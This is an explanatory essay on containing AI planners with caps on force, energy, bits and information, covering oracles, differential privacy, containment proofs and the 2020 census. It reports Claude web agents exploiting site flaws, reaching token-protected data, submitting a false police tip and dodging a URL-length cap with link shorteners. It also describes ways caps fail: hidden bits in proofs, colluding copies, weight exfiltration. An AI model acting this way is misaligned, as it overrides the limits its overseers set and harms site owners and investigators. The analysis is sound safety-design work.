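Limiting what a planner can observe does limit its chance of opening a lock, but not the consequences of opening it. *Do-Divergence* compares a controller with a blind copy that takes the same actions equally often but without looking. Its example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules. The KL divergence between the two controllers' outcomes is at most the mutual information between the original controller's actions and its observations. This follows because putting two distributions through the same process cannot increase the divergence between them. The bound is exact for the 50-bit lock, since raising the chance of opening it from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 1 gives a divergence of 50 bits.

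KL divergence is a weak guard against rare disasters, but the counting bound on emitted messages has a stronger counterpart for observations. A planner that receives k bits in all can see at most 2ᵏ different sequences of observations. Each sequence leads to one list of actions, which a blind planner could also carry out. Adding up the chances as before gives

chance of harm ≤ 2ᵏ · h,

where h is the chance of harm from the most dangerous list when a blind planner carries it out. A planner that has seen 40 of the password's 50 bits therefore has at most about one chance in a thousand of opening the lock with a single command.

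This bound covers any number of steps, as long as k counts everything the planner ever receives. By contrast, *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version of Touchette and Lloyd's theorem "very weak", because it leaves out the links between earlier measurements and the current action. A planner with a memory can violate that version by acting on something it saw several steps ago.

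The counting bound can be weak because h may not be small. Suppose somebody leaves the solvent open one day in 20, and running the plate at full power on such a day starts a fire. A blind planner that runs the plate at full power on a random day then causes a fire 5 per cent of the time. One bit of observation could double that, and with five bits the bound exceeds 100 per cent.

Useful work also takes far more than five bits. Locating one vial to the nearest millimetre on a bench a metre square takes about 20 bits, so locating forty takes about 800. A bound of 800 bits does not protect even the 50-bit lock, unless another barrier keeps the planner from seeing the password.

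### Circuits that used physics nobody had modelled

A designer might accept that drawback and instead try to control what the 800 bits describe, by providing a camera for the vials but no gas sensor. Experiments with evolved circuits show why this is hard.

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an experiment on a chip whose wiring can be changed by software. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the best designs in a population, had to connect 100 of the chip's cells into a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. Many people thought this was impossible. The circuit had no clock, and each cell responded in a few nanoseconds, roughly a hundred thousand times too fast to time the tones by itself.

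Each design was a string of 1,800 bits. The program loaded it onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored how much the average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. It tested 50 designs per generation for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. After about 4,100 generations, the output had no visible errors.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. The working part of the circuit used only 32 cells, and some of these had no connecting path to the output. Holding one of them constant severely degraded the circuit, even though no other cell used the result of its logic. Thompson suggests that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in an ordinary logic diagram.

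The genetic algorithm had no sensor for electromagnetic coupling and observed only a score every five seconds. Even if we count each score as 16 bits, the precision of the voltage readings behind it, that is only about 3 bits per second, though it adds up to about 4 million bits over 250,000 tests. The score depended on everything that affected the output, including effects nobody had modelled, so selection could favour designs that used those effects.

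*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a later experiment in which Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces its own regular signal. One of the evolved circuits instead acted as a radio, picking up signals from nearby computers and passing them on as its output. The designers had given it no antenna, but the circuit board's wiring served as one.

According to the summary in FoAM's *Adaptive Machines*, Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a sensor this way, an electrochemical "ear" built by Gordon Pask. In both cases the experimenters tested the device in a real environment, left the roles of its parts open, and used parts that responded to many kinds of stimulus. Bird and Layzell argue that only unconstrained physical systems in real environments can construct novel sensors. Two devices are weak evidence that nothing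 else can, but the reasoning about simulation is sound, because a simulator that leaves out radio waves can't reward a circuit for receiving them.

These results don't contradict Touchette and Lloyd either, since information about the unmodelled effects reached the selection process. The designer was wrong about what the planner could observe. The laboratory arm has sensors that measure the current in its motors, and footsteps near the bench may disturb those readings slightly. A planner that improves through real trials could learn from them to tell when the technician has left, without a camera or microphone. Keeping its search entirely inside the world model would prevent this, but then nothing would correct the model's errors.

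### Boxing an AI by limiting its inputs

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed an early scheme for containing an AI by limiting what it can observe. People would first compress a capable AI into the smallest program that can still learn, discarding most of its factual knowledge. They would then teach it one narrow subject, such as proving theorems, while controlling every input, a practice Drexler calls "knowledge metering". After each task, they would restore a saved copy to stop it from accumulating knowledge.

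Drexler argues that an AI can't work out some facts by intelligence alone. For example, an AI that has never seen any human language can't guess whether people speak English, Chinese or Klingon. He is right, and the same is true of passwords. But he warns that once an AI has samples of everyday knowledge, how much it could infer may be "extraordinarily hard to judge". He also notes that people could combine safe specialist systems into a risky one.

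A later version of the idea, called input boxing, relies directly on Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. The AI's available information is what it knew at the start plus what it has observed since, minus what it has used. The AI counts as boxed as long as this amount is less than a given harmful action requires. The approach is attractive because the required amount depends on the surroundings and not on the AI's intelligence.

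However, nobody knows how to calculate that amount, and it can be very small when a lock is involved. The subtraction is also doubtful, because a password still works after the planner has used it, whereas information about a gas molecule's position soon goes out of date. Supporters of input boxing reply that a key helps only an AI that already knows, or can find out, what to do with whatever it opens, which is a fair answer if the AI starts out ignorant.

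Today's most capable planners are built on language models that learned from trillions of words of human text. That text includes the facts that solvent vapour ignites and that people under pressure skip steps, and it describes how building controls usually work. Removing a planner's camera takes away none of this information. The planner would still have more information about the omitted variables than the world model that checks its plans, and could identify the most dangerous list of actions to carry out without observing anything.

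Input limits are more promising for a planner trained from scratch on a narrow task, such as moving the arm, but such a planner lacks the general knowledge that makes language models useful. Input limits can also keep any planner from learning facts that no training text contains, such as today's code for the gas valve or where the technician is standing now.

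## Do the limits hold over time, across copies and on every channel?

Most of the caps described so far apply to a single movement, message or choice. But a laboratory planner works all day, and it may run as several copies at once or affect the bench in ways nobody measures. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the limit on MCAS applied to each activation but not to the number of activations, and any other cap can have the same gap.

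### How budgets accumulate

The table shows what a planner can do in ten uses if the cap applies only to each use.

| Cap on each use | Limit after ten uses |
|---|---|
| 5 joules delivered | 50 joules |
| 11 bits emitted | 110 bits, or about 10³³ possible sequences of messages |
| 1 nat of KL divergence | 10 nats |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 10¹⁰ times the baseline's expected cost |

The quantilizer's limit looks far worse than the others partly because of its units. The factor of 1/q applies to each choice, and the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so n choices can make a sequence up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as under the baseline. In bits, each choice at q = 0.1 adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3, to the limit, so ten choices add about 33.

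A planner can reach the full factor of 10¹⁰ if the harm requires ten particular choices in a row, each of which a technician makes one time in ten. Technicians would then cause the harm once in ten billion attempts, and the planner could cause it every time. If each choice carries its own risk, and earlier choices don't affect later ones, the planner's total expected harm is only ten times the baseline's. A designer who can't tell which case applies has to assume the first. Keeping the overall factor to 100 would then require a q of about 0.63 for each choice, so the quantilizer could reject only the worst 37 per cent of options each time.

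A laboratory might prefer to give the planner a fresh budget every morning. This can be safe for energy, because the bound E_out ≤ E_in + S₀ applies to each day separately, with S₀ as the energy stored on the bench that morning. If the heat has dissipated overnight and somebody has put the glassware back on the floor, the previous day's energy no longer matters. But technicians remember messages and phones store them, so a sentence sent in March can combine with one sent in June. A budget for bits therefore has to cover everything the planner has sent that somebody could still act on.

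### Safe answers that combine badly

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example with two oracles. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each oracle would choose from a list L of 32 safe messages, but the reader would receive one of 1,024 pairs, and checking the messages in L does not show that every pair is safe. In the laboratory, "leave the solvent open to settle" and "warm up the hot plate" might each be safe on an ordinary day, but together they could start a fire.

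Checking pairs of sentences soon becomes impractical. The safety officer who could read 2,048 prepared sentences in 34 hours would need about 35 working years to read every ordered pair, at one minute per pair.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose settling each answer before asking for the next. If the designers can verify the first half of the answer, they reward the first oracle and shut it down before they run the second. If they can verify only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message that might lead its readers to release both oracles. Settling the answers separately removes the oracles' reason to cooperate. But two harmless answers can still combine badly, as with the solvent and the hot plate, so somebody still has to consider the answers together.

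A single oracle that answers only "yes" or "no" raises the same problem, because a series of its answers can spell out any text. A user could ask whether the first bit of a document is 1, then whether the second is, and obtain a 160-character message after 1,120 questions. Nobody would ask such odd questions by accident, and an operator could easily refuse them, but the answers to ordinary questions add up too. Twenty answers can form about a million different patterns, and an oracle that users trust might influence what they ask next.

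The operator can prevent that influence by fixing the questions in advance and resetting the oracle after each answer. This also makes the answers easier to check. Ten fixed yes-or-no questions have 1,024 patterns of answers, which the safety officer could review in 17 hours. If each question depends on the previous answers, there are still 1,024 patterns, but they involve up to 1,023 different questions, most of which nobody will have written yet.

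Checking each answer can also save most of the bit budget. Suppose an automatic check blocks every incorrect answer, and the laboratory shuts the oracle down the first time its answer fails. The facts determine the correct answers, so the oracle can choose only when to fail, if at all. With n fixed questions, that leaves n + 1 possibilities. A thousand yes/no questions would then give the oracle about 10 bits of choice instead of 1,000. However, this works only where a reliable check exists. The laboratory can use a pressure test to check whether a bottle is sealed, but it has no quick test for whether it should redesign its safety training.

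### Many copies at once

Ten copies of a planner that can each send a technician 11 bits count as one planner that can send 110 bits. The counting bound for one copy assumes that the copy can't influence the circumstances in which its message arrives, but those circumstances now include the other copies' messages. The copies may not need to communicate to cooperate. If they run the same program and each has its own number, they can all compute the same plan for dividing a message among themselves.

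Distance limits how much energy copies can combine, since arms in separate laboratories can't all push the same flask, but small risks still add up. If each of a thousand copies has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a fire on any day, the bound on the expected number of fires reaches one after a thousand days. Copies also tend to fail together. A plan that scores well because the world model omits solvent vapour will score well for every copy, so the fires could all happen in the same week.

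The remedy is to meter the copies as a group, just as a building needs a main fuse to limit its total current, even if every socket has its own. A thief stealing a model's weights could similarly get around a cap on each connection by using many connections. With a cap of one million bits per second on each, copying Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days over one connection but 18 hours over a hundred. A planner that can start new copies of itself can also multiply any allowance given to each copy. The designer therefore has to cap the total, or cap both the allowance per copy and the number of copies.

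### Differential privacy

Statistical agencies have a similar problem, because each table they publish may reveal a little about the people in it. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the example of a regularly updated count of people with a medical condition. The count alone seems harmless, but if it rises on the day you start a new job, your employer may work out that you have the condition.

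Differential privacy is a way to limit what such releases can reveal, even in combination. Its definition, as Gaboardi, in *Differential Privacy*, states it, compares two databases b₁ and b₂ that differ in one person's record. A randomized procedure Q is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[Q(b₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Q(b₂) ∈ S] + δ.

The small number δ relaxes the limit for rare outputs. If δ is zero, the definition caps the max-divergence between the two output distributions at ε nats. Limiting the same measure makes a quantilizer safe, but the baseline here is what the agency would have published if one person's record had been different.

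Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, illustrate the idea with a 52-year-old woman called Jessie. Suppose a database lists 523 women of her age in an area, or 522 if somebody replaces her record with a 60-year-old man's. What an attacker can learn about Jessie from the number 523 depends on what the attacker already knows, and experts disagree on what to assume about that. The agency avoids the question by adding random noise to the count, so that either database could produce either number.

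One simple method adds a random integer k with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). The probability of publishing n is proportional to e^(−ε|n − 523|) with Jessie's record and e^(−ε|n − 522|) with the replacement. The two distances differ by exactly one for every n, so one probability is always e^ε times the other. With ε = 1, this factor is 2.7 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. With ε = 0.1, the factor falls to 1.1, but the standard deviation rises to about 14.

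Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's record and is trying to decide between two possible records for Jessie. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the output equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the output's probabilities under the two records. With δ = 0, the odds can therefore change by at most a factor of e^ε, whatever the attacker believed before. The proof doesn't depend on a model of the attacker, just as the counting bound doesn't depend on a model of the planner. If the agency releases k sets of figures, each with fresh noise, the ratios multiply, so the budgets add up to ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ.

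Differential privacy's guarantee covers only the effect of one person's record. Kifer and colleagues point out that a study linking smoking to cancer lets an insurer infer a higher cancer risk even for smokers who never took part. Differential privacy permits this inference because the study would have supported it without their data.

### The 2020 census

The United States used differential privacy for its 2020 census, and the privacy-loss budget, ε, was publicly disputed. The Census Bureau (2021) set ε at 19.61 for the data states use to redraw electoral districts, 17.14 for the file on people and 2.47 for the file on housing. According to the Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021), its first four trial releases had used 4.0 for people and 0.5 for housing, and the next would use 10.3 and 1.9. The Bureau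 raised the budget again after data users asked for more accuracy, but refused requests for nearly perfect figures for individual blocks.

Because ε is an exponent, these increases are larger than they look. If we treat each total as a guarantee with δ = 0, the early budget of 4.5 allows an attacker's odds to change by up to a factor of 90. The factor rises to about 200,000 for 12.2 and about 330 million for 19.61. With a budget of 19.61, the theorem alone would not rule out an attacker going from one-in-a-million odds to near certainty.

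Kifer and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Bureau, reply that it is a mistake to summarize the protection with one number, and they work out separate guarantees for different kinds of inference about a person. Their defence is reasonable because 19.61 is the total for all the tables, and an attacker may care about only one characteristic. But the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) notes that a budget this high makes it harder to know how much protection people received.

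The privacy budget of 19.61 also does not cover everything the Bureau released. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) explain in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* that the Bureau excluded certain statistics, called invariants, from the budget as a matter of policy. For example, it published each state's total population without noise.

Many data users thought the Bureau had given up too much for this protection. A National Academies panel supported its aim but found that the new system had substantially delayed releases, led to sizeable cuts in the available data and harmed the quality of some of it. The main file on people and housing had 36 tables at block level, down from 73 in 2010. The panel blamed the delays mainly on the Bureau's late adoption of an untested method with no backup plan. It knew of no case of anyone outside the Bureau identifying people from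 the summary files of earlier censuses, which the Bureau had protected by swapping some households between areas. The Bureau argued that modern computing had made swapping ineffective against such attacks.

The Census Bureau's *Understanding Disclosure Avoidance-Related Variability in the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* estimates that the noise changes a county's population count by about four people in either direction, whereas other census errors could lower it by as many as 248 or raise it by as many as 230. That answers complaints about counties, but many complaints concerned much smaller areas and groups, where a change of a few people matters more.

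In June 2026, the government banned the method. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) prohibits adding noise to any statistical product from the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Agencies must instead make figures coarser, for example by rounding, or withhold them as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) confirms that the order covers differentially private noise, except in data already published, and warns that data for small areas may be less detailed. The bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that many data experts think the ban will make it harder, if not impossible, to protect confidentiality while publishing useful local data.

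Rounding alone provides no finite ε. If a count rises from 524 to 525 on the day you start a job, the count rounded to the nearest ten jumps from 520 to 530, and an employer who knows the other records can tell that yours caused the jump. Rounding may still protect people well in practice, but nobody can add up its protection over many releases as they can with ε.

The census budget was mathematically sound, but data users wanted more accuracy than a small ε allowed. The Bureau raised the limit, and the department in charge later abolished the system. A laboratory whose planner runs out of bits partway through the day would face similar pressure to raise the cap.

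### Flows that bypass the meter

A cap applies only to what its meter measures. Let C be the cap on the measured flow and u the flow that leaves by other routes. The general argument then gives

change ≤ f(C + u),

and the cap says nothing about u. For messages, u extra bits multiply the counting bound by 2ᵘ, so 10 unmeasured bits make it about a thousand times weaker. The proof therefore requires an assumption that no other flow exists, or at least a limit on its size.

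Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, make this assumption explicit for software. They study the agentic framework, the program that turns an AI model's outputs into actions such as reading a file or calling another program. They treat the AI as a procedure that may return any action the framework accepts, and prove that the framework follows its safety policy in every case. The proof doesn't depend on the AI's training, goals or intelligence.

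The proof compares two descriptions of the framework. One is a simple abstract model, and the other describes how the program operates in detail. The argument has three parts:

1. The two descriptions start in matching states.
2. Whenever the detailed version takes a step in response to an action, the abstract model has a matching step for the same action, and the resulting states also match.
3. If the abstract step follows the policy, so does the detailed one.

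By induction, the two descriptions match after any number of steps. Since the abstract model follows the policy for every possible sequence of actions, the detailed version does too. Moon and Varshney checked the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and applied it to PocketFlow, a small framework with four kinds of action. Their policy allows the AI to read files only within one folder, call only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. The proof shows that no sequence of actions can exceed this step budget.

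Moon and Varshney extend the result from the model to the running system by assuming "effect exclusivity", which means that every effect the AI can have on the outside world passes through the framework's action interface and is represented in the model as an event. Their proof does not cover direct network access that bypasses the framework, faults in the operating system or hardware, or information that leaks through timing or other side channels. They also recommend isolating the program with separate security software, but that software can fail too. They mention a recently disclosed flaw in the Linux operating system that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

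Effects that pass through the interface can also be harmful. The proof doesn't cover whether a message is true or manipulative, so a planner could use an approved messaging tool to tell the technician that an open bottle is sealed. The guarantee also depends on how narrow the permitted actions are. If one of them is "run any command", the proof shows little more than that the AI used a permitted action.

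The policy itself can fail to cover what it is meant to control. Moon and Varshney used language models to write formal specifications and tested the process in four runs on two programs. Every final proof passed, and each path through the program took at most 2.5 seconds to verify. But in one program, the specification template had no suitable place to record the important effects. When the language model had access to the program's code, it left the corresponding field empty, so the safety condition was true only because there was nothing to check. Similarly, a meter on a disconnected cable would always show that the planner was within its budget.

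For physical machines, effect exclusivity is easier to establish for energy than for information. Suppose the arm has one power cable and no battery. A meter on the cable measures all the electrical energy that enters, so the arm's total output, whether as motion, heat, sound or radio waves, can't exceed that amount plus the energy the arm already stores. This limit holds even if the designer hasn't identified every way energy can leave, but it is loose because motors turn much of their supply into heat.

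No such shortcut exists for bits. Devices also emit unintended signals, and at 3 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, even a tiny energy leak could in principle carry far more information than the message gate allows. A cap on bits therefore depends on finding and limiting every route information can take out, and on checking again whenever somebody changes the equipment.

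## Can the limits be tight enough and still permit useful plans?

A limit can prevent a harm and still permit a useful plan only if the harm needs more of the metered quantity than the plan does, however accurate the meter is. The margin, which is the amount the harm needs divided by the amount the plan needs, must be above 1.

The table compares seven tasks. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the arm lifts half a kilogram by a metre and that the sensor in explosive gas has 5 nanofarads of capacitance at 24 volts. For the model weights, the assumptions are that a theft would go unnoticed for ten days and that the service sends out 10 billion bits a day. The text below explains the estimates in the last two rows.

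| Task and harm | Capped quantity | Harm needs | Work needs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm beside people squeezes a hand | Force | 140 N | 4.9 N | 29 |
| Sensor circuit ignites hydrogen | Energy in one spark | 0.02 mJ | 0.0014 mJ | 14 |
| Laboratory arm ignites acetone vapour | Total energy | 1.15 mJ | 4.9 J | 1/4,300 |
| Thief copies model weights | Bits sent in ten days | 6.5 trillion | 100 billion | 65 |
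| Planner chooses between two drugs, one of them deadly | KL divergence | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | 1 |
| Machine-checked proof misleads a reader | Bits emitted | 1 | 177,000 | 1/177,000 |
| Web agent sends a false tip | Bits emitted | 336 | 1,120 | 0.3 |

The margin depends on the choice of quantity as much as on the task. The arm has a margin of 29 in force but only about 0.1 in energy, because a blow to the hand reaches its force limit at 0.5 joules and the lift takes 4.9 joules. The sensor has a margin of 14 for the energy in one spark, but 1/24,000 for the energy it uses in a second. A designer should therefore look for a quantity that causing harm takes much more of than doing the work. No such quantity exists for the two drugs, since picking the good one is as large a departure from the trusted policy as picking the deadly one. If the planner can specify any molecule, making the rare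 poison with certainty takes 20.7 nats, and the margin rises to 30.

A margin only slightly above 1 leaves little room for measurement error. If the actual flow can exceed the meter's reading by 30 per cent, the margin has to be above 1.3.

The high margins also depend on assumptions about the surroundings. The margin of 29 holds only if the gripper isn't holding a broken vial, the margin of 14 only if the hydrogen has mixed with air rather than pure oxygen, and the margin of 65 only if the thief has no other way to get the data out.

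### A proof of 177,000 bits

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper in which its AI model Claude settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which extends ordinary space to infinitely many coordinates but keeps lengths and angles. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator (a linear rule for moving points that stretches lengths by at most a fixed factor) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the one containing only zero, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace.

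According to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), the audited paper's source file has 22,064 bytes, or about 177,000 bits. Compression would probably reduce this to about a third. Anthropic also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean version has 3,753 lines, or about 1.5 million bits at 50 characters per line.

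These are small numbers for such a valuable result. A cap of one million bits per second is tight enough to prevent the theft of model weights, but it would let the 177,000-bit paper out in a fifth of a second. An 11-bit gate would block it. The number of possible 177,000-bit messages has about 53,000 digits, so neither random trials nor a safety officer could cover them all.

Other results vary widely in length. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a certain kind of polynomial map can be reversed. The post announcing the counterexample was 216 characters long, or about 1,700 bits. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) gives that proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would be roughly 7 billion bits.

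People can rely on these outputs, whatever their length, because the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The theorem is therefore true even if the planner that wrote the proof was careless or hostile. A planner could exploit a bug in the checker, and a long file gives it plenty of room to do so. Running several independently written checkers reduces this risk. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the invariant subspace proof and ran it through three checkers. It also removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes the statement false, and confirmed that Lean then rejected the proof.

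However, the checker doesn't limit what else the file can carry. Lean ignores comments, so the planner can write anything in them. It can also hide a message in the proof itself. If a proof has 1,000 places where either of two equivalent steps would do, the planner can encode 1,000 bits in its choices, and all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ versions will pass. A trusted program could strip the comments and put the names and steps in a standard order, but the planner could still send information by choosing between different arguments.

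A stricter arrangement would keep the proof inside a sealed computer. People would write the statement in advance and release only the checker's verdict, at a fixed time. The planner would then control only one bit, by choosing whether to supply a valid proof. Measured in bits, the margin would still be no better than 1, because one bit can be enough to cause harm. The arrangement would be safer because the checker prevents the planner from getting a false statement approved. The planner could still withhold a proof, and the people who choose the statements would have to be comfortable with the truth being revealed.

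This would give up most of what mathematicians want from a proof, which is an understanding of why the theorem holds. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published an explanation of Claude's operator. The loss would have been smaller so far for the Riemann hypothesis, since no human has read the proof.

The verdict also applies only to the statement in the file. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem the accompanying paper claimed. For Claude's proof, *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) points out that no machine compares the Lean statement with the paper's. A person can compare them in this case because the statement is short. Go Check Yourself traced its definitions and found that it does express the Hilbert-space problem. A proof that a plan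 for the laboratory bench is safe would be much harder to check this way, because its statement would have to describe the bench.

A limit on inputs might have prevented this result. On 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction from a related OpenAI result published in October. It reached its own proof nine days later, and the paper acknowledges that the construction influenced it.

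### Agents on the open web

A web agent is an AI system that reads pages, fills in forms and sends messages on live websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on such sites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. In some cases, Claude used a basic flaw in a site's software to run commands on its server. In others, it submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, or reached data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token.

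The best-known case occurred on 18 July 2026, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a tip about a murder it knew nothing about. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, nearly 12 weeks later.

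ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes a line from the form: "I may have information regarding this case." Without the full stop, that is 42 characters, or 336 bits at 8 bits each, though other fields in the form may have added to this. A single 160-character text contains 1,120 bits at 7 bits each, so a cap that allows an agent to send one text also allows it to send three such tips. The harm required even fewer bits than this, because once an agent has legitimately filled in a form, for example to test whether the fields work, the choice between submitting it and closing the page is one bit.

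The protected data are a real example of a lock whose password is an access token. Park (2026), in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, says that in one case Claude found the token in a file on the site itself. Limiting what the agent could observe would have prevented this only if someone had known the file was there.

Another type of case directly involved a cap, which limited the length of the addresses that Claude's tool for fetching web pages would accept. Several models got around it with free services that replace a long address with a short one. The short address complied because the cap counted only the characters sent to the tool, not those in the long address that the outside service had stored.

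Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. This matters for any cap that is too tight for the task, because a persistent planner will look for a way around it. The planner may find one if the limit is set in software, but not if the motor itself can't push any harder.

Anthropic describes the real-world impact of this behaviour as minimal and considers the behaviour much less severe than some earlier incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Even so, it came close to a cap of zero by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. According to Park, the cutoff will last until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Without the internet, testers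 can't realistically imitate a search for obscure information. A stored copy of the web would let an agent search without sending anything to outsiders, but it would soon be out of date, and the agent couldn't use it to book a train ticket.

### The dilemma

The low margins in the table have a common cause, which also threatens the high ones.

1. A coarse bound should hold whatever the world model omits, so it has to hold in the worst surroundings that the law permits.
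2. In the worst surroundings, a tiny amount of the capped quantity is enough to cause the harm. It might ignite vapour, open a lock or reach a reader who will act on a single word.
3. Useful plans need more than that amount.
4. A cap that excludes the harm in all permitted surroundings therefore excludes useful plans too.
5. To raise the cap safely, somebody has to state which triggers, locks or readers are absent.
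6. That statement is itself a model of the surroundings, and it can omit things.

If all six steps hold, the designer has to choose between a useless planner and a guarantee that depends on a model after all.

A short calculation shows what the guarantee is then worth. Let A be the set of surroundings that fit the statement in step 5, and suppose that the cap excludes the harm everywhere in A. The harm can then occur only if the real surroundings lie outside A, so

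chance of harm ≤ chance that the real surroundings lie outside A.

If the safety officer is 99 per cent sure that nobody has left solvent open, the designer cannot guarantee a chance of fire below 1 per cent, however exact the physics is. The real surroundings also have to stay in A while the planner works, and an arm that can unscrew the solvent bottle can move them out of A.

Step 2 is false for harms that consist of a flow through the meter. Sending 6.5 trillion bits through a connection takes that many bits in any surroundings, and a gripper limited to 100 newtons can't itself squeeze a hand with 140. Preventing these harms by this route doesn't require a list of triggers. The exception is narrow because it covers only one route to each harm. A short message might persuade an employee to carry the weights out on a disk, and a light push on a button could start a hydraulic press.

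The sensor circuit avoids the dilemma at step 3. It can work with its spark energy kept below what even hydrogen needs to ignite in air, so it can be useful beside the most sensitive gases the standard covers. This still relies on the assumption that those gases are mixed with air.

For most other tasks, steps 1 to 5 seem right, because the vapour, the web forms and the human readers all need less than the work does. Step 6 is also true, but it doesn't establish how often the smaller model will be wrong. The three replies below all start from that open question.

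### An inventory of hazards

A list of hazards, like the earlier list of energy stores, is much smaller than a full world model. If thirty objects on the bench can each be in any of ten states, a full model has to predict what the arm's actions would do in up to 10³⁰ combinations, whereas the list has thirty lines. Errors in the list are also easier to keep on the safe side, since listing a half-empty bottle as full makes the bound looser but still valid.

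The weak point is that the list of hazards may be incomplete. If a safety officer has a 1 per cent chance of overlooking each of thirty hazards, the list will be complete only 74 per cent of the time. A second officer who makes independent mistakes would raise this to 99.7 per cent. But two people with the same training tend to miss the same things, and neither can see vapour, so a gas detector would probably improve the list more than a third officer would.

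This reply works for the sensor circuit, because the standard for explosive atmospheres already groups the relevant gases. It also works for an arm in a fenced cell that somebody inspects every day, and for the laboratory arm if the staff lock the solvent in a cabinet the arm can't reach. For model weights, the inventory is the outgoing connections and the devices that can store a copy. That list is short enough to check, although a security team has to keep it up to date.

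The reply fails on the open web because the inventory would have to include every flaw in every site's software and everyone who might read what the agent sends. The owners of the sites in Anthropic's report had evidently not found all the flaws in their own software. Park reports Anthropic's view that some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Such instructions list what is safe instead of what is dangerous. A designer could go further and let the agent visit only twenty inspected sites, which would make the inventory feasible again but cut the agent off from the rest of the web.

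### A safety record

The second reply is that a baseline with a good safety record can replace an inventory of hazards, because the record is evidence of safety even if nobody can list them.

For the two drugs, this can work well. Suppose the trusted policy has chosen between them at random for 2,000 batches, and none has harmed anyone. By the earlier calculation for failure-free trials, the average chance of harm per batch is below about 0.15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A planner that always picks one drug can at most double this bound, to 0.3 per cent. Nobody needs to model what either drug does in a human cell. The guarantee would be too weak for a medicine that millions of people take, but a longer record would strengthen it.

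Short harmful texts are harder to exclude. Like the short harmful answers that Anchored Decoding can't exclude, the false tip was not improbable. A genuine witness might write the same sentence, so a baseline built from what visitors type into the form would give it a fairly high probability. The tip was harmful because the sender knew nothing about the murder, so a suitable baseline would have to record what careful people do in the agent's position, with a made-up task and no information. Suppose that human testers in that position submit a sensitive form once in 10,000 tasks. A quantilizer that samples from the best tenth of their behaviour would then do so at most once in 1,000. That is a real guarantee, but Park notes that Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, and a few thousand runs at that rate could still produce several false tips. It would also take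 a great deal of human testing to establish the one-in-10,000 figure.

A baseline would be useless for the invariant subspace proof. Mathematicians had failed to find the proof for decades, so a baseline drawn from any record of their writing would give it a tiny probability, and a tight cap on divergence would exclude it. Baselines suit routine work with a long record, such as making established drugs or sending standard messages to staff. They are least useful when people want the planner to find something new.

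### A loose cap as one layer

A designer can also accept the dilemma and install a cap that is too loose to exclude every harm. A budget of 100,000 bits per day would let a web agent send about 90 ordinary texts, or nearly 300 tips like the one in Philadelphia. This cap would not have prevented that incident, but it would prevent the agent from sending a million such tips. Limiting the number of submitted forms would be better still. A limit of ten per day across all copies of the agent would allow at most ten false tips through forms, however long they were.

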